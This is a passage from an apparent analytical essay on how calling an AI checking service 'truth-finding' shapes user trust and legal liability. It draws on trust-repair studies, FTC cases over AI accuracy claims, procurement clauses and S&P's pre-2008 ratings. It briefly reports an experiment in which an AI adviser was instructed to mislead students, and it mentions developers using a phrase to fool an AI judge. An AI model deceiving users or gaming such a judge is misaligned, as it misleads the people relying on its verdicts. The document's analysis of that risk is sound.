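Trust in the AI advisers also started high and fell when they made mistakes, although the researchers had expected it to build gradually. In the fourth experiment, which recruited paid participants online and gave everyone feedback, an AI adviser won 83% of its first disagreements and a human adviser won 50%. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI adviser guessed correctly. Users may therefore start out trusting an AI checking service more than it has earned, however it is described, and calling it truth-finding might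 add little to that trust.

Knowing something about the subject did help. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that AI advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure of their original answer, and about one point with people who were 50% sure. Users of an oversight mechanism tend to be unsure, because they consult it about claims they can't judge.

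Users are worst off when the mechanism is their only source of ground truth, because they never get the kind of feedback that helped the students. Running the statement through the service again or asking another AI model is a poor substitute, because models so often make the same mistakes. Somebody has to check a sample of verdicts independently and tell users which ones were wrong. The students got this feedback immediately after each question. We don't know whether an annual accuracy figure would have a similar effect, and the way people responded to a stated accuracy of 50% gives some reason to doubt it.

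### When an error looks like a lie

A description might also affect what kind of fault users see. Someone who promises the truth and turns out to be wrong may look like a liar, whereas a wrong estimate is a mistake. Trust researchers make a related distinction between competence violations, which suggest that someone lacks the skill for the job, and integrity violations, which suggest that they don't keep to acceptable principles.

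In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant, and showed them a filmed interview. The recruiter mentioned an allegation from the candidate's last job, that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. The error was the same in both versions of the film, but in one she had made it because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

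An apology generally repaired trust better than a denial when the candidate was accused of acting out of ignorance, and a denial did better when she was accused of acting intentionally. Kim and colleagues had predicted this from the way people draw conclusions from single events. People take one home run as proof of skill, because a bad player couldn't have hit it, and they discount a strikeout because even good players sometimes strike out. But they take a single embezzlement as proof of dishonesty, because they assume that an honest person would never embezzle. Admitting a lapse of skill therefore does little damage and allows the speaker to promise improvement, while admitting a dishonest act confirms that the speaker is dishonest. The pattern appeared in the students' ratings of the candidate's integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but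 not in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

Denying everything would be a mistake for operators. In a second study, Kim and colleagues revealed whether the candidate was guilty, and when she was, an earlier apology left her better off than an earlier denial. A council that has found the 1998 flood in its own records already has the proof. Silence is also a poor option. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, argue that refusing to comment neither answers a charge of dishonesty nor promises better work, and two laboratory studies supported their argument.

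A statistically minded operator would naturally reply, "we always said that 5% would be wrong". On Kim and colleagues' reasoning, this should repair trust badly, because it admits the error, which harms trust, without the regret or offer of change that would help restore it. It might work better with users who knew the figure from the beginning, because the operator has broken no promise to them. None of these studies tested it.

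An explanation can help, at least after ordinary mistakes. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people a chatbot's errors and asked them to choose between apologies. People generally preferred an apology that explained how the error happened, but they had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a citation. An invented source looks more like a lie than a wrong reservation time does, so perhaps no apology was good enough, though the participants may just have been unsure what to make of the error.

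The idea that a truth-finding description makes errors look dishonest has two parts: a bolder promise makes people suspect a worse motive, and apparent dishonesty is harder to apologise for. Kim and colleagues provide decent support for the second part, but they told participants what the candidate's motive was supposed to be, so they did not show that a bolder promise makes people suspect a worse one. The evidence for that is thin and mostly unfavourable. "Trustworthy" is a more moral word than "reliable", yet Dorsch and Deroy found no difference in blame.

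People also suspect dishonesty even when nobody has promised them the truth. At the end of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had talked to the unhelpful adviser rated how likely it was to have made honest errors and to have been instructed to mislead them. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The adviser had in fact been instructed to mislead them, but the students thought honest error was about as likely, even though the instructions had warned them that the adviser could be wrong. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, an allegation of mere ignorance lowered ratings of the candidate's integrity as well as her competence.

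The idea is more convincing when applied to the operator's promise than to the individual verdict. The flood verdict was an honest mistake, but a brochure that promised "the facts" was misleading if the operator already knew its error rate. When the operator cites that rate in its defense after the flood, it gives the council evidence that it knew. Changing the description could turn a competence violation into an integrity violation. This is an inference that none of these studies tested.

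### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares what users do after the same mechanism makes the same error when it is described as a truth-finder, a game or an estimate. None of them tests the game description at all. Users who think of a verdict as the result of a contest might check the losing side's arguments, or they might trust the service less, even when it is right. The experiments on wording also mostly measure trust or liking, and more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

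A simple experiment could test this directly. Participants would read one of three brochures for the flooding service and then receive the same 20 verdicts, one of them false. Half would learn the right answers as they went along. The researchers would record how often participants followed the correct verdicts and whether they followed the false one. They would then reveal the flood, ask whether the false verdict looked like a mistake, a developer's trick or a lie, and test how participants responded to an apology, a denial and a reminder of the error rate.

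It would need far more people than most of the experiments so far. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 38% and 48% would require about 380 participants per group, or nearly 2,300 across six groups. Khadpe and colleagues' second study had 20 people in each group.

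## How the law treats claims of accuracy

If no apology satisfies the council, it may sue the operator or complain to a regulator. The outcome then depends partly on what kind of statement the brochure made. US law distinguishes roughly four kinds. A statement of fact is one that evidence can prove or disprove, such as "the service judged 950 of 1,000 test statements correctly". An opinion reports what the speaker thinks, and a prediction what the speaker expects to happen. Puffery is promotional language that a court considers too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as "the smartest checker on the market".

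False statements of fact carry the most legal risk. An opinion or prediction isn't usually unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong, but it may be if the speaker never believed it or hid how little basis it had. Puffery generally can't support a legal claim, so Standard & Poor's argued that its promises of objectivity were puffery when the US government sued over them after the 2008 crisis. The type of lawsuit also matters. When the journalist John Stossel sued Meta for defamation, a court treated fact-check labels as protected opinion, while Donald Trump sued the pollster Ann Selzer for consumer fraud over an inaccurate election poll.

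### When an opinion leaves out its basis

The Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the leading American case on misleading opinions. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued. An appeals court let their case proceed on the basis that the stated belief was wrong.

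The Supreme Court decided that a company's sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact when events disprove it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015). The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about what it knew or how it investigated, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

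Justice Elena Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful. Investors will assume it has asked a lawyer. If it hasn't, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement may mislead investors even if the company sincerely believes it. The company doesn't have to disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement with several senior colleagues. The case note *Securities Act of 1933* points out that an investor who sues must also identify the particular facts the company left out, and can't simply assert that the opinion had no good basis.

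*Omnicare* interprets a securities statute and would not directly govern a town council's contract, but its reasoning easily applies to one. An operator that writes "in our assessment, this site has never flooded" implies that it assessed the question sensibly. If it had lost access to the flood records six months earlier and kept issuing verdicts, the council would have good reason to feel misled.

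### One service, four sentences

A regulator usually has less to prove than a customer. To establish deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, must show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and to affect what that consumer does, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived. A customer who sues for fraud generally also has to prove that the operator knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and that the customer relied on it and lost money.

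Suppose the brochure says the flooding service "finds the truth". Taken literally, this promises that every verdict is right, and one false verdict disproves it. The operator will therefore argue that nobody would take it literally. The council has to persuade the court that a reasonable buyer would take those words as a definite promise, and it may well fail unless something else in the brochure makes them more specific.

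The claim "It is 98% accurate on this test set" is much easier to test. If a regulator reruns the test and finds 50 errors in 1,000 statements instead of 20, the claim is false. The FTC also expects advertisers to have evidence for such a figure before they publish it, so it can object to an unmeasured figure without proving what the correct one is. If the figure is correct, the critic must make the harder argument that the brochure led the council to expect the same accuracy on planning applications, and that the operator had no good reason to expect it.

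If the operator says "this is our assessment", the dispute moves to what the operator believed and did. The council would have to show that the operator doubted the verdict or concealed something important about how it was reached. The word "our" could itself be misleading if no employee ever read the verdict, because the council might reasonably have assumed that one did.

The statement "This is the result of a contest under these rules" is true whenever the operator followed the rules. The council would have to prove that the operator broke them or concealed a serious problem, such as a phrase that developers were already using to fool the judge. The council could also argue that anyone would take winning as a sign of being right, but an operator that had published the rules and claimed nothing more would have a decent answer. Calling something a contest can create other legal problems,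 as in the dispute between prediction markets and US states over gambling law.

The vaguest of these sentences may therefore be the safest for the operator, even though it promises users the most. Someone who believes that the service finds the truth expects no errors, while someone who reads "98%" expects about 20 in every thousand. Anyone with the test set can check the 98% figure, but the claim to find the truth is much harder to disprove because the operator can dispute what it means.

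Courts excuse vague praise as puffery on the assumption that reasonable buyers discount it. That is plausible for coffee, which customers can taste, but less plausible for a service whose customers can't tell whether its verdicts are right. It is unclear how much a slogan like "truth-finding" would mislead them, since small differences in wording have often had no measurable effect on trust. But an operator's lawyer would still have reason to prefer the slogan to a stated accuracy rate, which could be proved false.

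### Two error rates that attracted regulators

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. According to the National Law Review, the agency said the tool did no better than a coin toss. At 53 percent accuracy, it would make about 470 mistakes in 1,000 texts, instead of the 20 customers had reason to expect.

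The FTC explained that Workado had claimed to use a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when developers had trained the model to classify only academic writing. A detector can do well on academic papers but badly on blogs. Workado could not easily reply that its figure applied only to academic text, because it had claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text, according to an FTC notice (2025).

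The final order, issued in August 2025, forbids Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Goodman and Metrey's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (2025) reports that the company must also notify customers. Workado may keep selling the same detector if it describes the product accurately. What counts as good enough evidence is still unsettled, though Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects it to include information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

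Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false content that an AI model states confidently. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the company's error rates "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported. Paxton's announcement gave no measured rate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, so the public still doesn't know who was right.

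A rate that low is hard to prove or disprove. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for this test, but clinicians would have had to review them. The figure also means little until the company explains what counts as "severe" and whether it is counting errors per summary or per sentence.

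The settlement focuses on those definitions. Pieces must clearly disclose what its advertised metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, although the company told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one. Pieces paid nothing, while the Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims*, 2024).

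Both regulators objected to numerical claims. Two cases are too few to establish that numbers attract more enforcement than slogans do, particularly since an agency's budget and politics also affect which companies it pursues. But if Workado had promised only to reveal the truth about who wrote a text, the FTC would probably have had no figure to compare with its 53%.

### Accuracy as an unstated promise

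In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which an AI company could count as deceiving customers about accuracy even if it never stated a figure. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that told the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws requiring changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC reasons that consumers expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate answers, so a company that steers its system towards some other goal may be deceiving them, even if it is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. A company could avoid the problem by saying clearly that it has other priorities, according to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

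Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* points out that the proposed statement extends the law of deception from what companies say about their products to how they design them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* explains that the FTC also cites AI companies' own marketing as evidence of what consumers expect. That would make "it finds the truth" a riskier slogan than the puffery defence suggests, because the agency could use it to show what buyers had reason to expect. However, the policy targets deliberate steering and would not obviously cover a service that tried to be accurate about the flood and failed.

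The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for those systems. Developers can't avoid shaping a model's answers, and many questions have no agreed answer for a company to steer away from. The comment period ended on 31 July 2026, and the agency appears not to have adopted a final version yet.

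### Truth-seeking as a contract term

The US government has also tried to require truthfulness in the AI it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Under the second, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

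In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put this into contracts. The memo requires them to ask every vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that wants more can ask for benchmark scores, bias tests or the standing instructions the vendor gives the model. Contracts should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo sets no minimum accuracy, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

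In an actual contract, the requirement becomes mostly a promise about process. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a standard clause under which the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs. The contractor must also document known weaknesses and warn users about them. If the government reports "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense. The department can withhold payment if the contractor breaches the clause and fails to correct the breach in time.

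One false answer would not normally breach this clause. It is headed "truth-seeking", but its duties fit a statistical description better. This resembles a shift of description, except that the contractor and the department can both read the weaker wording before anything goes wrong. Officials who see only the heading may still expect more than the contract provides.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, weakened its wording in public over several months:

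| Version of the GSA clause | What it asks of the contractor | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Commercial efforts to ensure that the system follows the principles, including that it "must be truthful" | Suspension, and reasonable decommissioning costs with no cap if the agency terminates |
| June 2026 draft | To ensure that the developer builds and monitors the model under principles that still include truthfulness | Capped decommissioning costs, only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem |
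| Final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Suspension at any time, and decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also let the government test for truthfulness with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. Secrecy would make it hard for vendors to train models to pass the test, but a vendor that failed might never learn why. The June version required the government to explain the basis for its decision, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under the final text, the government keeps its right to assess truthfulness, and a contractor has seven days to report any material change that makes outputs materially less truthful, according to Will's *GSA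 issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

Vendors had lobbied hard for changes. In comments described in FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026), Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything that another company's "probabilistic" AI does. The weaker wording may reflect the difficulty of promising truth, but companies also had a financial interest in promising less, and the drafting history doesn't show how much each contributed.

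### Declared accuracy in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A provider that sold a high-risk system with only a slogan about its accuracy would break this rule, even if an American court would treat the slogan as puffery.

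The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A service that checks planning applications for a council would probably fall outside the listed areas, but it might be covered if a court used it to research the facts of a case.

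Users can check a declared accuracy figure, but a single figure can be high even when a large share of accusations are wrong. A good declaration would include separate accuracy rates for true and false claims, and the share of test claims that were false. The Act requires "relevant" metrics, so what must be declared will depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret that word.

### Whether a rule should mention truth

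The best argument for requiring truth in a rule is that users want truth. A vendor can supply every document on the budget office's list while its model keeps giving wrong answers, and it can declare an accuracy figure from a test that has little to do with the customer's work. A duty to be truthful covers failures that nobody thought to measure, and makes it harder to dismiss a false verdict as part of the expected 5% error rate.

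Somebody has to decide what is true, often without ground truth. The council can check its own records about the 1998 flood, but on a contested question about history or economics, the judge may be an official whose employer cares about the answer. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the final GSA wording broadly, though he thought it left less room for abuse than earlier drafts. In the same article, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, welcomed the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

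The objections are strongest against a rule that makes payment depend on every answer being true, because no vendor can guarantee that and the rule gives the government a pretext for punishing vendors it dislikes. They are much weaker against a duty to correct particular errors that independent records have established. A council could ask for both that duty and a declared error rate for statements like its own. If the council then complained about the flood, the operator could cite the error rate in its defence, but it would still have to correct the file.

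## Credit ratings after the 2008 crisis

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. At Standard & Poor's (S&P), the largest American agency, grades run from AAA down to D, and investors treated AAA as nearly free of risk. In the years before 2008, S&P and its rivals gave AAA ratings to thousands of securities backed by American home loans. Most of those issued at the end of the housing boom later lost that grade, and in the lawsuits that followed, the agencies had to defend how they had described their work.

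### From home loans to a letter grade

Investment banks created mortgage securities by pooling thousands of home loans and dividing the right to the borrowers' payments into slices called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbed the first losses, and the senior tranche lost money only after losses had used up every tranche below it.

The bank sent the rating agency a file on every loan, including the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The agency used a model to estimate how many borrowers would default in a bad economy and how much each default would cost. From these estimates, it calculated how large the lower tranches, which absorbed losses first, had to be for the senior tranche to earn AAA. A committee voted on the rating, and a surveillance group monitored the loans afterwards and could recommend a downgrade. The bank paid the agency's fee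 and could go to a competitor if it disliked the likely rating.

Banks also built collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which pooled tranches from lots of mortgage securities and divided the pool into new tranches. To rate one of these, the agency had to assume how likely the original tranches were to fail and how likely they were to fail together.

An invented example shows how much depends on the second assumption. A pool contains ten loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults loses all its value. The bottom tranche absorbs the first two defaults and the middle tranche the next two, so the senior tranche loses money only if at least five loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 600.

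But the borrowers share a housing market. Suppose house prices have a one-in-ten chance of falling, and each borrower has a 55% chance of defaulting if prices fall and a 5% chance if they don't. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default overall, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.25. The senior tranche is now about 45 times as likely to lose money.

Now suppose a CDO buys the middle tranches of ten such pools, and its own senior investors lose money only if at least five of those tranches do:

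| Chance of a loss | Independent defaults | Shared housing market | If house prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Middle tranche of a pool | 7.0% | 10.8% | 97% |
| Senior tranche of a pool | 0.16% | 7.4% | 74% |
| Senior tranche of the CDO | 0.03% | 10% | Almost 100% |

Any fall in house prices is almost certain to hit the CDO's senior tranche, but an analyst who assumed that defaults were independent would think it was the safest item in the table. The agencies assumed some correlation, but too little, and they also underestimated how many borrowers would default.

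The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. A Senate investigation found that over 90% of AAA ratings on subprime securities (those backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit) from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Sues Standard & Poor's for Fraud in Rating Mortgage-Backed Securities*, nearly every collateralized debt obligation that S&P rated between March and October 2007 failed.

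A downgraded security doesn't necessarily lose money, though. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in 2018 that AAA mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That figure excludes CDOs, and a bank that had to sell in 2008 could have lost more.

The number of failures also doesn't prove that an agency behaved badly, because one fall in house prices hit all of these securities at once. Thousands of wrong grades could come from a single honest misjudgment about housing. To prove fraud, the government needed evidence about how S&P had reached its ratings and what it had promised investors.

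### Objective opinions

In a code of practices published in 2004, S&P described its mission as providing "high-quality, objective, independent, and rigorous analytical information". Under the code, the issuer's fee "must not be a factor" in a rating, and ratings "shall not be affected" by an existing or potential business relationship. These passages appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, which ended the case in 2015. Moody's made similar promises. In its 2005 annual report, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2013), the company pledged to reinforce trust in the "accuracy, independence, and reliability" of its products.

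When investors sued, the agencies emphasised that ratings were opinions. Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013) explains that the agencies had often defeated fraud claims by arguing that an opinion is actionable only if the speaker did not genuinely believe it.

S&P could consistently describe its ratings as both opinions and objective. It used the phrase "rating opinion" in the same code, and it called the ratings objective because it said it produced them without regard to who was paying. A rating produced that way could still be wrong. S&P was therefore making a weaker claim than if it had fully described its ratings as truth-finding, although an investor who saw "objective" next to "AAA" might not have noticed the difference. S&P's description changed more clearly later, when its lawyers argued that nobody should have relied on the promise about process either.

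### The government's suit and the puffery defence

The Justice Department sued S&P and its parent company, McGraw-Hill, in February 2013 under a 1989 law. Carrier Management explains that the law allows the government to seek penalties for losses affecting federally insured financial institutions. The department had identified more than $5 billion of such losses.

Standard & Poor's (2013) replied that the government was suing it for failing to predict the full scale of the housing collapse when virtually everyone else had failed too. That would be a decent defence against a charge of being wrong, but the government alleged that S&P had weakened and delayed improvements to its models for fear of losing business. It also alleged that by 2007 S&P knew its ratings on many mortgage bonds would not hold, yet kept rating new CDOs as if the bonds inside them were sound.

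Quinn Emanuel separates two theories of fraud in the complaint. The first is that S&P deceived investors by promising independence while it adjusted its models to protect its market share. The second is that its ratings on more than 700 CDOs did not reflect its true opinion. Only the first theory depends on how S&P promoted itself, so a company that had never called its work objective could still face the second.

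S&P asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its statements about objectivity and independence were puffery. It also insisted that its ratings had been objective, but called this "beside the point", according to the ABA Journal's *Credit-ratings firm seeks dismissal of US suit*.

Judge David Carter rejected S&P's argument in July 2013 and called it "deeply and unavoidably troubling". In a passage reproduced in Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light*, he wrote that all the "shalls" and "must nots" in S&P's code were specific claims about current policy, not "mere aspirational musings". Posner's *S&P Loses the First Round Against the DOJ* reports that S&P had also submitted the code to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it applied for official recognition, and had tried to avoid stricter regulation by telling Congress that it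 was objective.

S&P had argued that the banks could not have been fooled because they had the same information and models as its analysts. Judge Carter asked whether S&P was therefore claiming that its ratings had no predictive value at all. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he didn't rule on whether S&P had committed fraud.

Another court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, had already accepted the puffery defence for similar statements. In *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash* (2012), shareholders in McGraw-Hill complained that the company had misled them about S&P's integrity and objectivity. The judges upheld the dismissal of the case, calling the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. The shareholders tried again with the Justice Department's complaint as new evidence, but lost over one judge's dissent in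 *Boca Raton Firefighters and Police Pension Fund v. Bahash* (2014). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year, according to *Supreme Court Denies Plaintiffs' Petition for Certiorari in Securities Case Against McGraw-Hill* (2015), published by Cahill, the firm that represented the company.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The shareholders relied on remarks such as an executive's comment on a conference call that the code showed the company's "dedication" to independent decisions, whereas Carter was reading the rules in the code itself. The shareholders had also bought stock in McGraw-Hill, while the government sued over losses on securities that S&P had rated. Shareholders who sue for securities fraud must meet strict pleading rules, and the appeals court thought this complaint fell far short of them. Each of these differences could have affected the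 outcome, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of S&P's wording.

### What S&P acknowledged

S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half as a federal penalty and half for 19 states and the District of Columbia. There was no trial, and the settlement contained no finding that the company had broken the law (Kell, 2015, *S&P will pay nearly $1.4 billion to settle financial crisis litigation*). S&P paid the California pension fund Calpers another $125 million in a separate deal. Moody's settled similar federal and state claims in 2017 for about $864 million.

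S&P acknowledged in a detailed statement of facts that in 2004 the head of its CDO group wanted the next version of its rating model to have little effect on one line of business and to win market share in another. He resisted changes a senior analyst proposed because he thought they would lose S&P business. In 2005 S&P showed a new version to investment banks. One bank responded that the old version gave the "best" ratings of the three big agencies on certain low-quality pools, and that S&P would be giving up this advantage. A manager then reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the launch.

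If S&P's managers had thought of rating as a game, the banks' praise for their old model should have worried them. Banks could compare the three rating agencies and hire the one that was easiest to satisfy, so their praise was a sign that the model might be too lenient. S&P instead treated it as a reason to keep the model.

The agreed facts also show how S&P responded once it began to detect errors in its ratings:

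| Date | What happened inside S&P |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | The head of mortgage surveillance circulated a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble", showing severe delinquencies in more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year |
| January 2007 | Her group discussed a deflating housing bubble |
| 7 February 2007 | Surveillance staff recommended public warnings on tranches from about 30 deals |
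| 12 February 2007 | A committee that included staff who rated new securities approved warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals |
| June 2007 | After a colleague predicted heavy losses, the head of surveillance wrote that even AA and AAA securities could default |
| 10 July 2007 | S&P publicly put 612 classes of subprime securities on watch for a downgrade, and large-scale downgrades began two days later |

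S&P's surveillance group saw signs of trouble about eight months before the company gave investors a large-scale warning. Several colleagues of the group's head said she regularly complained that executives were stopping her from downgrading securities because they feared for the ratings business. But she wrote after the February decision that she was "fine with where we are".

The government described the facts in its settlement with S&P more strongly than the agreed statement does. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, an official said S&P had admitted facts demonstrating that it misrepresented itself to investors. The agreed statement mostly reports what particular employees wrote, or what they said their colleagues had told them. PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing.

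S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in revenge for the company's 2011 downgrade of the United States, and acknowledged that the evidence it had received did not support the claim.

### Free speech in New York and opinion in Australia

Before the government's suit, the agencies' main protection in American courts was the First Amendment. Courts had often treated ratings like newspaper commentary on matters of public concern, so investors had to show "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

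In 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin limited the rating agencies' defence that their ratings were protected opinions. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors had sued over notes from Cheyne, an investment vehicle that held subprime debt and went bankrupt in 2007. Scheindlin held that an agency doesn't get the same protection when it distributes a rating to "a select group of investors" instead of the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* (2009). She also rejected the agencies' reliance on disclaimers that called ratings opinions. Insurance Journal reported that she described their fees as more than three times the normal rate and dependent on Cheyne getting the ratings it wanted.

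Like Carter, Scheindlin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and her reasoning left public ratings mostly protected. In a later ruling in the same case, she placed ratings between facts and puffery. Constantine, in *Justice or Retribution* (2013–14), quotes her observation that a rating is neither an objectively measurable fact nor like a preference for one cuisine over another. Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm, says the case settled in April 2013, two weeks before trial.

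An Australian court did decide a case in full. In 2006 a group of local councils in New South Wales bought notes that the bank ABN Amro had designed and S&P had rated AAA. These "Rembrandt notes" were complicated bets on corporate credit rather than mortgage securities, and the councils lost more than 90% of the roughly A$17 million they invested. According to Insure Reinsure, S&P argued that its ratings were merely opinion and that only the most imprudent investor would rely on them alone.

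In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that a rating expresses an opinion but still found S&P liable. According to Hamilton (2012), S&P told investors through the AAA rating that it thought the notes had an extremely strong capacity to pay, and that it had reached this view on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. S&P knew that both claims were false. Jagot held S&P, ABN Amro and the company that sold the notes to the councils each responsible for a third of the loss. She also rejected the argument that the global financial crisis was the real cause of the loss (quoted in North Coast Voices).

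Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in 2014. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) stresses that the councils could not check the rating or analyse the notes themselves, and that S&P knew investors would depend on it. The judges held that S&P therefore owed these investors a duty of reasonable care. By then, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed. It had assumed the notes were much less volatile than they were, and ABN Amro had given it misleading information.

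The councils did not have to show that the agency had advertised its ratings as true. The Australian court's reasoning is close to what the US Supreme Court later said about opinions in *Omnicare*, but the Australian court went further by holding the agency liable for carelessness.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress declared that rating agencies' work is "fundamentally commercial", so they should face the same standards of liability as auditors and securities analysts. Investors suing for securities fraud could now argue that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its own method relied on. The Act also required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations, and it created a dedicated SEC office to examine every registered rating agency each year.

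Another provision of Dodd-Frank backfired almost at once. It repealed an SEC rule that had exempted the major rating agencies from expert liability since the early 1980s. Under American securities law, an expert who consents to be named in the official documents for a public offering can be liable for false statements in the expert's part. Investors don't have to prove intent to deceive, and to avoid liability the expert has to show that the work was reasonable.

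The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in offering documents. They said that ratings were opinions about the future and that they could not accept an expert's liability for them. But SEC rules required the documents for a public offering of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so issuers could not sell these securities publicly without the agencies' consent.

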